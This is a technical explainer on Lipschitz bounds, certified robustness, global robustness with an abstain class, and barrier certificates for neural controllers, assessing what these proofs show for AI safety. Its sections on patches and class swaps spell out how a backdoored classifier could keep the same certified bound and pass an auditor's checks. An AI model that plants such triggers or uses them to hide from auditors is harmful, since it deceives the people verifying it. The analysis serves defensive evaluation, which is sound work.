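# What certified global Lipschitz and robustness bounds imply for AI safety

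## Lipschitz bounds, certified radii and global robustness

A Lipschitz bound on a neural network is a proven limit on how far the network's output can move when its input moves by a given distance. Researchers in machine learning adopted these bounds because of adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, that a network gets wrong even though they differ from an ordinary input by too little for a person to notice. Testing can find adversarial examples but cannot show that none remain. A Lipschitz bound can prove that there are none within a computable distance of a correctly classified input. Because the bound is a theorem about the network, this guarantee also covers attacks nobody has thought of yet.

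Proofs about trained networks are rare, so a proof that covers every possible input is an obvious piece of evidence to use in arguing that an AI system is safe. How strongly it supports that argument depends on exactly what it proves.

### Distance and steepness

An image classifier is a function F that takes a list of pixel values and returns one score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. A norm measures the length of a list of numbers, and the distance between two images is the norm of their difference. Most work on Lipschitz certificates uses the Euclidean, or l2, norm, under which the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between pixel values. Under the l∞ norm, the distance is the largest absolute difference. All inputs within distance ε of an image x form a norm ball around x.

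A number L is a Lipschitz bound for F if, for the inputs x and x′ in question,

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

A network's Lipschitz constant is the smallest number L such that the distance between any two outputs is at most L times the distance between their inputs. Any larger number is also a valid bound, so a bound of a million is correct for a network whose constant is 3, but much less useful. A global bound holds for every pair of points in the input space, including unrealistic inputs such as television static. A local bound covers only pairs inside a ball around one particular input. It can be far smaller than a global bound because a network may be steep in one region and nearly flat in another.

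When researchers call a classifier Lipschitz, they mean that its scores satisfy the inequality. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on the field, that the predicted class can't satisfy it, because the class jumps from "cat" to "dog" with nothing in between. People mostly care about the class, which is connected to the scores by the margin, the gap between the highest score and the second-highest.

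### From margin to certified radius

A classifier is locally robust at x, with radius ε, if it assigns every input within ε of x the same class as x. A certified radius is a distance for which this has been proved. The proof covers only the stability of the prediction, which may still be wrong, as Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position*. Given a Lipschitz bound, a certified radius can be computed with one division. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) gives the short derivation.

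Take an input x whose top class is y, and let j be any other class. Now move the input by some δ. The score of y changes by an amount a and the score of j by an amount b, so the gap between them shrinks by at most |a| + |b|. The Lipschitz bound limits the length of the whole change in the score list, and a and b are two entries in that list, so

√(a² + b²) ≤ L · ‖δ‖

For a fixed value of √(a² + b²), the sum |a| + |b| is largest when the two are equal, and it is then √2 times that value. The gap therefore shrinks by at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖. As long as this is less than the margin, no other class can overtake y, whichever j is the challenger. Hence

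certified radius = margin / (√2 · L)

Suppose the two highest scores are 2.0 and 1.5 and L is 1. The margin is 0.5, so the radius is 0.5/√2, or about 0.354. The smallest change in the scores that produces a tie lowers the top score by 0.25 and raises the runner-up by 0.25, so both equal 1.75. This moves the score list by √(0.25² + 0.25²), which is also about 0.354, and because L is 1, the input must have moved at least that far.

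The factor of √2 is specific to the Euclidean norm. If both input and output distances use l∞, each score can change by the full L · ‖δ‖, so the divisor becomes 2L. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, covers the general case. No such factor is needed for a two-class network with a single score whose sign decides the class. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) gives the radius for such a network as the absolute value of the score divided by the Lipschitz bound.

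Doubling every score changes the example's scores to 4.0 and 3.0 and its margin to 1.0. It also doubles L to 2, so the radius is still 0.354, and no prediction changes. Similarly, dividing a network's scores by any finite bound on its Lipschitz constant makes the network "1-Lipschitz" without changing its robustness. A Lipschitz constant therefore gives no information about robustness unless the margin is also reported.

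A margin quoted without a Lipschitz constant is no better. Brau and colleagues plotted how the margin falls off around one small photograph for two classifiers, an ordinary 56-layer network called ResNet-56 and a network built to be 1-Lipschitz. ResNet-56 starts with a margin of 10.2 and loses all of it within a distance of about 0.07, where its prediction fails. The 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image, so its prediction provably cannot change within that distance in any direction. The formula implies that its margin is only about 0.34, a thirtieth of ResNet-56's. No true Lipschitz bound for ResNet-56 can be below about 100, because the formula would then certify an area in which the prediction changes.

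### Where L comes from

The usual way to get a bound goes back to 2013. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues), which gave adversarial examples their name, treated a network as a chain of layers and bounded how much each one can stretch a distance. If one layer can at most double a distance and the next can at most triple it, the pair can stretch it at most sixfold. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, the constant is the largest singular value of W, which is the largest factor by which W can lengthen any vector. The common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never stretches a distance. So L is a product of numbers that a computer can find one layer at a time.

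These products are very large. For the image classifier AlexNet, Szegedy and colleagues found bounds between 2.75 and 11 for the eight layers, which multiply to about 790,000 with the normalisation layers left out. With that bound, the formula certifies a radius of nine millionths for a margin of 10. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018), by Virmaux and Scaman, reports 36 million for AlexNet using an automated version of the product, and roughly 5.5 million using a more refined estimate.

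Much of this is slack in the method. If one layer stretches the horizontal direction tenfold and shrinks the vertical one tenfold, and the next layer does the reverse, together they leave every distance unchanged. The true constant is then 1, but the product bound is 100. Computing the true constant is impractical in general. Virmaux and Scaman proved that exact computation is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, so there is no known method whose running time stays manageable as such networks grow. For three-layer ReLU networks, even approximating the constant to within any fixed factor is NP-hard, according to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025). As Szegedy's group noted, a small enough upper bound rules out adversarial examples, though a large one does not show that they exist.

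The alternative is to build the network so that the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is a tight bound. Most researchers do this with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Every such layer has a constant of exactly 1, and so does any chain of them. Brau and colleagues sort the methods by where the constraint enters. Some designers add a penalty to the training objective that pushes each weight matrix close to orthogonality but doesn't guarantee it. Others leave the trainable parameters free and compute the weights from them with a formula that always returns an orthogonal matrix, such as the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ. Hu and colleagues build the constraint into the optimiser, so that each step moves along the curved surface formed by the orthogonal matrices. All of these methods need layers that have a global Lipschitz bound, and the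 attention layers in language models don't have one.

Designing a network to have a Lipschitz bound of 1 helps because the proven bound is then close to the true constant, so dividing by L makes the certified radius only slightly smaller than it could be. The value 1 itself gives no advantage, by the scaling argument.

The certified radius also depends on the margin, which ordinary training does not push to be large relative to L. Tsuzuku and colleagues added √2 · c · L to the score of every wrong class during training, where c is the radius they wanted, so that lowering the loss required a margin large enough to certify c. On a small image network, the median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02. They estimated that with ordinary training, the computed bound was about 40 times the true global constant, which was itself only about 13 percent larger than the local one. The certificates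 were therefore weak mostly because the product was loose, and hardly at all because the bound was global. The new training reduced the factor of 40 to 1.4. If c is extremely large, however, the best the network can do is return the same scores for every input, which makes it perfectly robust but useless.

### Global robustness and the abstain class

The certificates discussed so far each cover a single input. A classifier that uses two classes and always answers cannot be robust at every input, because inputs on either side of the boundary between the classes can be arbitrarily close together and still receive different classes. To be globally robust, a classifier that uses both classes must abstain near the boundary.

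*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) defines global robustness for a classifier with an extra output, ⊥, which means that it abstains. The classifier is globally robust at distance ε if, for any two inputs within ε of each other, it assigns both the same class or abstains on at least one. Regions assigned to different classes must therefore be separated by a region of ⊥ at least ε wide. A classifier that always abstains also meets this definition, so global robustness is useful only if the classifier is also accurate.

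Their construction gives the abstain class its own score, which is the runner-up's score plus the most that the gap could shrink within ε. The classifier therefore answers only when the answer is certified at radius ε. With the single bound L used above, the abstain score is the runner-up's score plus √2 · L · ε. (Leino's group also give a version with a separate bound for each class.) Take the scores 2.0 and 1.5 again, with L = 1. For ε = 0.3 the abstain score is 1.92, so the classifier answers with the top class. For ε = 0.4 it is 2.07, so the classifier abstains.

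Certifying each input at radius ε/2 guarantees global robustness at ε. Suppose two inputs no more than ε apart received different classes, each with a certified radius of ε/2. The point halfway between them would be within ε/2 of each, so it would have to receive both classes, which is impossible.

Leino's group proved that if local bounds suffice to certify a finite set of points at radius ε, another classifier exists that gives those points the same classes and certifies them all at that radius with a global bound. This countered the common view that global bounds were too crude for certification, because on ordinary networks they are so large that they certify almost nothing. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a classifier, but on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, training brought the global bound down to 15.8, several orders of magnitude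 below that of a conventionally trained network. A search for steep spots showed that the true Lipschitz constant was at least 70 percent of the bound. The global approach is also fast, since L needs computing only once. Certifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set took under half a second, compared with more than ten hours for randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of each input and gives a guarantee that holds only with high probability.

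Other papers use "global robustness" for related properties. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), it is a relation between two runs of a network on nearby inputs from a fixed box, with one tolerance for the inputs and another for the outputs. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) uses confidence instead of an abstain class. Under the older confidence-based definition, no small change may turn a high-confidence classification into a different one, even one with low confidence. The paper found that even intuitively secure networks could fail this test. Its weaker version allows a change to a low-confidence classification, because a person may be checking those anyway. Here, the term has the meaning Leino's group gave it.

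### Certified robust accuracy

Researchers compare whole networks by certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and for which its certified radius is at least as large as a chosen radius. This is a lower bound on the share that is correctly classified and robust at that radius, because an input without a certificate may be robust even though the proof was too weak to show it. Attacks give an upper bound, since an input is not robust if an attack within that radius changes its classification. For Leino's CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 36/255, the lower bound was 58.4 percent and the upper bound was 69.2 percent, compared with 77.0 percent accuracy on unaltered images.

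The figure 36/255 is a convention. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, it is the distance covered by changing a single colour value by 36 of its 255 steps, or all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by about two thirds of a step each. Hu and colleagues report the following for their largest models, which have up to two billion parameters on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes.

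| Test set | Radius | Correct (%) | Correct and certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 92.7 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | 63.6 | 55.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 | 45.5 | 35.0 |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

The two ImageNet rows come from separately trained models, because a network trained to certify the larger radius needs larger margins. Those margins lower its accuracy on unperturbed images by 16 points.

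## What the inequality rules out by itself

A Lipschitz bound limits how much two outputs can differ, relative to the distance between their inputs, but it doesn't determine either output. A risk score that is 0.2 on every input satisfies the inequality with L = 0, as does one that is 0.9 on every input.

The inequality excludes pairs of nearby inputs with very different outputs. It also limits the range of the outputs, because if no two inputs are more than D apart, then no two outputs are more than L · D apart. A small enough L therefore implies that the function is nearly constant, but does not determine what the constant is.

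### Swapping two classes

If we swap the "cat" and "dog" outputs of a classifier of animal photographs, so that each score appears under the other's name, the new classifier is wrong on every cat and dog that the old one got right. If those are the only two classes, a network with 95 percent accuracy becomes one with 5 percent accuracy. But the swap only reorders the squared differences that make up the distance between two score lists, so L is unchanged. The margin at each input is still the gap between the same two numbers, so every certified radius is unchanged too. An auditor given L and a complete list of certified radii could not tell which of the two networks the developer had deployed.

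The argument works for more than swaps. Let T be any change of the outputs that preserves distances, so that ‖T(u) − T(v)‖ = ‖u − v‖ for all outputs u and v. Then

‖T(F(x)) − T(F(x′))‖ = ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

and the altered network satisfies the same inequality as the original. Whatever follows from the bound alone must therefore remain true after every such change. "These two outputs differ by at most 0.1" passes this test, and "this output is correct" fails it. So does "this input is safe": for a risk score between 0 and 1, T can replace every score r with 1 − r, which turns a good detector of danger into one that is wrong in exactly the cases that matter, with the same Lipschitz constant.

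T can also add a fixed amount to one entry. Adding a large enough number to the "cat" score makes a network answer "cat" for every photograph it is likely to receive, without changing L. This does change the margins, so an auditor with the certified radii might notice it. The swap is harder to catch because it changes neither L nor the radii.

The same gap appears between two definitions in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021). Lipschitz robustness limits the distance between the outputs at a training image and any nearby image, without referring to a label. Classification robustness requires every nearby image to receive the training image's true class. Neither property implies the other. If a network's confidence that a digit is a 7 falls from 51 to 49 percent, its output has barely changed, but the answer may flip to 9. If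 the confidence rises from 51 to 91 percent, the output has changed a lot, but the answer is still 7.

A small L does not force a network to divide its inputs sensibly. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) proved that for any division of the inputs into two classes, provided that each class includes its own edge, some 1-Lipschitz function is positive on one class and negative on the other. One such function is the distance from x to the nearest member of the negative class, minus the distance from x to the nearest member of the positive class, all divided by two. Neither distance can change faster than x moves, so half their difference can't either.

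A Lipschitz bound does not limit how intricate the boundary between classes can be. Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network to follow the outline of a Koch snowflake, a near-fractal curve. They also assigned random labels to the CIFAR-100 photographs, which left no meaningful rule to learn, and trained another 1-Lipschitz network until it reproduced 99.96 percent of the labels. A proven bound of 1 holds for that network just as it does for a useful one. However, the score has to be close to zero near a boundary, so a network that follows a very intricate boundary can give only small certified radii.

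### What known values add

A known output breaks the symmetry. Suppose that someone has run the network on some inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, and recorded the scores y₁, y₂ and so on. Each record confines the score at any other input x, because f(x) can differ from yᵢ by at most L · d(x, xᵢ), where d is the distance. Taking the tightest limit on each side gives

max over i of (yᵢ − L · d(x, xᵢ)) ≤ f(x) ≤ min over i of (yᵢ + L · d(x, xᵢ))

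This is the McShane–Whitney envelope. Sanjuan, Sánchez Pérez and Arnau (2026) set out its properties in *Robust Pair–Restricted Lipschitz Regression with Global–Local Transfer*. The upper and lower limits, as functions of x, are themselves L-Lipschitz and pass through all the recorded values, so either one could be the true function. The envelope is therefore the tightest bound on the score at x that L and the records imply. Its width at x is at most 2L times the distance to the nearest recorded input.

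Suppose a network assigns a risk score between 0 and 1 to inputs x between 0 and 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for danger, and two runs give f(0) = 0.1 and f(1) = 0.3. If the Lipschitz bound L is 2, the score at x is at most 0.1 + 2x and at most 0.3 + 2(1 − x). These limits guarantee a score below 0.5 only when x is below 0.2 or above 0.9. On the 70 percent of the interval in between, the score may cross the threshold and even reach 1. For example, a function that rises from 0.1 at slope 2, levels off at 1, and falls at slope 2 to 0.3 matches both outputs and satisfies the bound.

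If L is 0.5, the two limits meet at x = 0.7, where both equal 0.45. Two runs are therefore enough to show that the score stays below the threshold on the whole interval. In general, the limits meet at a height of 0.2 + L/2, so the same is true for any L below 0.6.

| L | Upper limit at its highest | Inputs cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | all |
| 1 | 0.7 | below 0.4 and above 0.8 |
| 2 | 1 | below 0.2 and above 0.9 |
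| 10 | 1 | below 0.04 and above 0.98 |

More runs would shrink the gaps, but how many are needed depends heavily on the number of input dimensions. Runs can also refute a claimed bound. The two recorded outputs here differ by 0.2 for inputs a distance of 1 apart, so a claimed bound of 0.1 for this function would be wrong.

A certified radius is a calculation of the same kind with a single record, the margin at x.

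The envelope bounds the network's score rather than the actual danger, and "cleared" means only that the score is below 0.5. If the network gives a dangerous input at x = 0 a score of 0.1, the envelope guarantees that inputs close to it also score low, whether or not they are dangerous. The records can be used to identify which of the many functions allowed by L the developer has built. Checking whether that function is accurate requires comparing the recorded scores with whether the inputs were actually dangerous.

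### A patch that the bound permits

Painting a white square of 5 by 5 pixels in the corner of a black colour image changes 75 values from 0 to 1, since each pixel has three colour values. This moves the image by √75, or about 8.66. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the score list can then move by up to 8.66, and the gap between two scores by up to √2 times that, about 12.2. The margin of the 1-Lipschitz network in the example from Brau and colleagues was about 0.34, far less than 12.2, so the inequality doesn't rule out such a patch changing the answer.

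It also allows the patch to change the answer on every image. Let g be the score of an ordinary 1-Lipschitz network that tells two road signs apart, where a positive score means "speed limit" and a negative one means "stop". Let h be 1 minus the distance between the 75 corner values and pure white. The distance to a fixed point never changes faster than the input does, so h is 1-Lipschitz. The larger of two 1-Lipschitz functions is also 1-Lipschitz, so a deployed network whose score is the larger of g and h is 1-Lipschitz too.

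When the patch is present, h equals 1. The network outputs "speed limit" whatever the rest of the image shows, and its certified radius is at least 1, about seven times the conventional 36/255. When the corner is a middling grey, its distance from white is 4.33 and h is −3.33. The score is then g, unless g is below −3.33, which would mean a certified radius more than 20 times the conventional one. The tampered and untampered networks both have a proven global bound of 1. On test images without a nearly white corner, they will in practice give the same answers and certificates, and therefore have the same certified robust accuracy.

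Security researchers call a behaviour like this a backdoor when somebody plants it during training so that a particular input triggers it. Cullen and colleagues list backdoors among the attacks that fall outside the usual certificates. Patches can also fool networks that nobody has tampered with. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal and colleagues, 2023), which defends certification, mentions patches that make autonomous vehicles read stop signs as speed-limit signs. A Lipschitz certificate would exclude the white square on a black image only if the certified radius at that image were at least 8.66, which requires a margin of about 12.2 when there are several classes and L is 1.

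### Inputs that may already have been changed

Each certificate so far has started from an untampered image, but a deployed classifier receives images of unknown history. Cullen and colleagues argue in their Theorem 1 that a certificate of size ε at an input may belong to the correct class or to an incorrect one, so its existence alone gives no information about whether someone has attacked the input.

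Suppose that a two-class, 1-Lipschitz network gives a photograph of a cat a score of 0.24, where a positive score means "cat". The certified radius is then 0.24. An attacker changes the photograph by a distance of 0.5, and the score falls to −0.2. The network now answers "dog" with a certified radius of 0.2. Both certificates are correct, and the second proves that no further change smaller than 0.2 will turn the answer back to "cat". This also happens in experiments. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports tampered images that networks misclassified but still certified.

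Cullen and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a classifier that returns the same class for every input, with confidence 0.75. Every point gets a certificate, even though the predictions are useless.

Wong and Kolter (2017) had already given a good reply to this argument in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*. They certified networks by enclosing all the outputs an attacker could reach from a given input. They proposed flagging every input that could not be certified, and showed that this would catch all adversarial examples within the chosen distance, though it would also raise some false alarms. Mangal and colleagues state the guarantee as a theorem. If the attacker can move an image by at most ε, and the image the network receives has a certified radius of at least ε, then the original image is inside the certified ball and the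 network would have given it the same class. They conclude that the received image is not an adversarial example.

According to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026), the standard way to use a certificate is to accept the prediction if the input that arrives has one and otherwise abstain. The paper adds that the certified region has to contain everything the input could have been before the attack. The direction of the change doesn't matter for norm balls, because distance is the same both ways, but it does for text, where a defender who fears inserted words has to certify against deletions.

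The theorem holds for the cat image, but it doesn't help the defender. A defender who assumed that attackers could move an image by at most 36/255, or 0.14, would have accepted the answer "dog", because the radius was 0.2. That assumption was false, since the attacker had moved the image by 0.5. A defender who had assumed 0.5 would have refused the answer. The right value of ε depends on the attackers, so it can't be found by analyzing the network. The white patch can move an image by up to 8.66, far more than any ε in common use.

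Cullen and colleagues accept the guarantee for attackers who stay within ε, but point out that the prediction may still be wrong and that someone may still have altered the image. Both points are correct and consistent with the theorem, because Mangal and colleagues count an input as adversarial only if the alteration changed its class. Under that definition, a certificate shows that any tampering within ε did not change the class. The defender still doesn't know whether anyone tampered with the image, but for most purposes doesn't need to.

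Theorem 1 is true, but Cullen and colleagues go too far in claiming that the only reliable information a certificate scheme can offer is the absence of a certificate. If ε is justified, the presence of a certificate is informative too. They also expect certificates to produce "security theater", because users will think "guarantee" covers more than it does. This prediction may well be right, but the theorem doesn't support it.

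Certified robust accuracy addresses a different part of the objection. It counts only predictions that match the labels, which the inequality does not use. The constant classifier would therefore score 10 percent on ten equally common classes. The swapped classifier would also do badly. It would have the same share of certified predictions as the original, but it would lose credit for every cat and dog that the original classified correctly.

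Mangal and colleagues proved that if an attacker can move each input by up to ε, the network's accuracy cannot fall below its certified robust accuracy at ε. A certified image keeps its predicted class within ε, so if that class was correct and the true class also stays the same within that distance, the prediction is still correct. The proof assumes that natural images of different classes are at least 2ε apart, which is plausible for radii as small as 36/255.

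The theorem concerns the whole population of inputs, and a test set is only a sample. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the two are likely to differ. For a random sample of 10,000 images, the size of the CIFAR-10 test set, the measured share exceeds the true share by more than about 1.2 percentage points less than 5 percent of the time. The 81.7 percent that Hu and colleagues report at 36/255 therefore supports a floor of about 80 percent on correctness under attack for new images from the same source, provided that the test images played no part in choosing the network. Stability alone could not establish this floor.

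The user of a deployed classifier has one image and no label, so the relevant number for that user is how often a certified answer is right. Zargarbashi and colleagues report the shares needed to calculate this for ImageNet networks with randomized smoothing, a different way of obtaining certificates to which the same distinction between stable and correct applies. For ResNet-50 at a radius of 0.14, 70.1 percent of the test images had certificates, and 56.1 percent had certificates and were correctly classified. About one certified answer in five was therefore wrong, even without an attack. At a radius of 0.75, the shares were 45.5 and 41.1 percent, so about one certified answer in ten was wrong.

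Here the network was more often correct on images with larger certificates, and a user could reasonably take that into account. But this correlation was measured for one network on one collection of photographs, and it holds only while new images come from the same source. An attacker who can submit any image, without having to stay close to an original, can choose to send only images that the network both misclassifies and certifies.

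## What the bound supports when joined to other facts

Certified robust accuracy combines a Lipschitz bound with labelled test images. Engineers and theorists also combine such bounds with other facts, such as a model of how a vehicle moves, to prove things they couldn't prove from either alone. The conclusions are only as reliable as those added facts.

### Tests that cover a whole region

A Lipschitz bound L extends a single test result to nearby inputs, by the McShane–Whitney envelope. Suppose a risk score must not exceed 0.5 and a test returns 0.4. The slack is m = 0.1, so if L = 10, the score stays within the limit for every input within m/L = 0.01 of the tested one. If a finite number of tests covers a whole region in this way, they prove that the score stays within the limit for all of the region's infinitely many inputs.

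Take the region of all inputs made of d numbers between 0 and 1, and measure distance in the l∞ norm. Each test then clears a cube with sides of 2m/L. Cubes stack without gaps, so the number of tests needed is

⌈L / (2m)⌉^d

where the brackets mean rounding up. With L = 10 and m = 0.1, that is 50 tests along each axis. No other arrangement does better. If we place 50 positions along each axis, spaced 1/49 apart, we get 50^d points, and no two of them fit in the same cube because 1/49 is more than 0.02.

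The Euclidean norm requires a finer grid, because a grid cell's corners are further from its centre than its sides are. Mulagaleti and Del Prete's rule for this case makes the grid √d times finer along each axis.

| Numbers in the input (d) | Tests, l∞ norm | Tests, Euclidean grid |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 5,041 |
| 5 | 312.5 million | 17.6 billion |
| 3,072 (a CIFAR-10 image) | about 10^5219 | about 10^10576 |

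In the l∞ norm, the count passes 10^80, a common estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe, at 48 dimensions.

A smaller L is of limited help. For images, with a slack of 0.1 at every test, a single test in the middle of the region is enough if L is 0.2, but the score can then vary by only 0.2 over all possible images. If L is 0.21, each axis needs two tests, for a total of 2^3072, or about 10^925. Larger slack helps more. An input with a score of 0.1 has a slack of 0.4, so testing it clears a cube four times as wide as testing an input with a score of 0.4. Even so, proofs of this kind are practical only when the input consists of a few numbers.

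### Controllers and barrier certificates

Many machines meet that condition. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, use a car on a race track as their running example and describe its state with five numbers: two for position and one each for heading, speed and turn rate. A controller has to keep the car on the track indefinitely, and no test can run that long. Wang and colleagues explain that a safety certificate replaces this requirement on whole trajectories with one that engineers can check at individual states.

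The kind of certificate that matters here is the barrier certificate, a function B that assigns a number to every state. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*, state the conditions for systems that move in steps:

- B is zero or negative at every state in which the system can start.
- B is positive at every unsafe state.
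- After one step, B is at most c times its previous value, for some fixed c between 0 and 1.

If a system starts with B at or below zero, B is still at or below zero after one step and, by induction, after every later step, so the system can never reach an unsafe state.

Suppose a robot moves on a line between walls at −1 and 1. It starts within 0.5 of the centre, and at each step the controller moves it halfway back to the centre. Let B(x) = |x| − 0.8. B is at most −0.3 at the start and is 0.2 at the walls, so the first two conditions hold. The third holds for c = 0.5, with a slack of 0.4 at every position, because B at the next position, x/2, is |x|/2 − 0.8, while half the current value of B is |x|/2 − 0.4.

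An engineer who could only run the controller would find this slack at each position tested, and would need to know how far each test reaches. Moving the robot by τ changes B at the current position by at most L_B · τ, where L_B is the certificate's Lipschitz bound. It changes the controller's action by at most L_π · τ. The dynamics, the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state, have a bound L_f, so the next position changes by at most L_f · (1 + L_π) · τ. Adding up the effects on both sides of the third condition, a test covers all positions within τ if its slack is at least

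τ · L_B · (c + L_f · (1 + L_π))

For the robot, L_B and L_f are both 1 and L_π is 0.5, so the required slack is 2τ. A test with a slack of 0.4 therefore covers the points within 0.2 on either side. Five such tests cover the line from wall to wall, which proves that the robot never hits a wall, however long it runs.

Multiplying separate bounds gives a looser result than necessary here, as it does for the layers of a network. The formula allows one step to move two nearby positions up to 1.5 times as far apart, but this controller always halves the distance between them. With the true factor of 0.5, three tests would be enough.

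The proof thus needs three bounds, only one of which is on the controller network. It also assumes that the model of the dynamics is right, that the system's state is known, and that the list of unsafe states is complete.

Zhi and colleagues relax the assumption about the state by allowing random sensor noise. A controller with noisy sensors may not be certain to stay safe, so they also give conditions that bound the probability of staying safe. B must be nonnegative everywhere, be at least 1 at unsafe states, and not rise on average from one step to the next. The system then stays safe forever from a starting state s with probability at least 1 − B(s). Their grid check for this version requires the slack given above with 1 in place of c. They trained neural networks as certificates on four standard control tasks. When they searched for certificates of complete safety, no controller that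 received one failed in simulation.

High probabilities make the check harder. A guarantee of 99.9999 percent requires B to be at least a million times larger at unsafe states than at the start. Where B is that small, its slack is tiny, so the grid has to be very fine. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) uses the logarithm of the certificate, which has to rise by only about 14 over the same range. Together with a tighter way of computing Lipschitz bounds, this made it possible to verify controllers at probabilities as high as 99.9999 percent.

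Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, reduce the number of samples by checking less densely where B is far below zero. If B is −1 at some state, it can rise by up to 1 in one step without becoming positive, so a rough check is enough there. They divide the region into bands by the value of B and use a coarser grid where B is lower. In their example, a two-dimensional state must stay at a distance between 0.4 and 2.8 from the origin. A uniform grid needed 2,064,837 samples. Using 11 bands reduced this to 111,581, and the check took less than six seconds on a laptop.

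It isn't clear that this run amounts to a proof. Mulagaleti and Del Prete estimated the Lipschitz constant of the controlled system at 1.4325. The argument requires an upper bound on the constant, but the simple estimation method they suggest, which samples many pairs of states and takes the steepest slope, can only give a lower bound. They also derive a version of the method that uses random samples and holds with a chosen confidence, but the number of samples still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

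A certificate can also become outdated if a new obstacle appears in the machine's path. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recomputes the certificate only in a box around the obstacle. The method keeps all but the last layer of an earlier certificate network. On a grid of states, each condition, including its Lipschitz slack, is then linear in the new last layer's weights, so a linear program can solve for them. If this fails, the method also adjusts the controller, and as a last resort it retrains both the certificate and the controller inside the box.

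The repair method succeeded every time in tests on four small control tasks with five new obstacles each. On Mountain Car, a toy problem about driving up a hill, the first repair took 322 seconds and the next two took 29 seconds each. Retraining everything took 1,114 seconds for the first obstacle and did not finish within two hours for the second. The repaired controllers earned 16 percent less reward on average than the originals. The method relies on the machine's perception system to locate the obstacle, so the new proof doesn't cover an obstacle that the system misses.

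### Growth over many steps

A barrier certificate needs Lipschitz bounds for only one step. Without a certificate, an engineer might try to bound the system's future states by following it forward step by step, but the bound would soon become too loose to use. If one step can multiply the distance between two states by up to L, then T steps can multiply it by up to L^T. This is the product bound for a network's layers, with the same layer repeated T times. For L = 1.01, the factor after a thousand steps is about 21,000.

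Mulagaleti and Del Prete's system takes ten steps per second. With their estimate of 1.4325 per step, the bound allows two starting states 0.01 apart to be more than 5.6 apart after 18 steps, or 1.8 seconds. No two safe states are that far apart, so by then the bound no longer rules out any pair of safe states. The barrier certificate avoids this growth because it tracks the sign of B instead of the distance between trajectories.

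If L is at most 1, the system does not amplify existing errors. Suppose a gust of wind pushes it off course by up to e at every step. With L = 1, the total error after T steps is at most T · e. With L = 0.9, the effects of earlier gusts fade, and the total never exceeds e/(1 − 0.9), or 10e. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) describes how to prove that errors fade in this way even when the ordinary distance between trajectories sometimes grows for a while. The proof uses a contraction metric, a measure of distance that varies from state to state and is chosen so that, by that measure, neighbouring trajectories always approach each other.

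Contraction doesn't show that the destination is safe. A controller that steers every car to the same spot is strongly contracting, whether that spot is a parking space or the edge of a cliff.

### When inputs shift after testing

Test results describe the inputs that the testers had, and the inputs in deployment usually differ somewhat. A Lipschitz bound can limit how much the average result changes, given a measure of how far the inputs have shifted. The measure is the Wasserstein-1 distance, W₁. To compute it, pair the test inputs with the deployment inputs so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. That smallest average is W₁. (For continuous distributions, the pairing assigns probability instead of individual inputs.)

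If the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on an input, has a Lipschitz bound L, then the losses within each pair differ by at most L times the distance between the two inputs. Averaging over all the pairs gives

average loss in deployment ≤ average loss in testing + L · W₁

If the test loss is 0.01, L = 2 and W₁ = 0.05, then the average loss in deployment is at most 0.01 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.11. The bound holds for every shift of that size, including one chosen by somebody who knows the network's weights. The shift might move every input by 0.05, or one input in a thousand by 50.

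L in this formula is the Lipschitz bound of the loss, and the plain error rate, like the predicted class, has no such bound. A substitute loss equals 1 for every wrong answer and falls linearly to 0 as the correct class's lead grows to a chosen value γ. This loss is never smaller than the error, so an upper bound on its average also bounds the error rate. By the reasoning behind certified radii, it has a Lipschitz bound of √2/γ for a 1-Lipschitz network, which is 2 for γ = 0.71. In the example, this guarantees an error rate of at most 11 percent.

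The pairing must also match inputs that have the same label. If the deployed system receives more photos of cats and fewer of dogs than the test set contained, some photos of dogs have to be paired with photos of cats, and the pixel distance between them doesn't account for the change of label.

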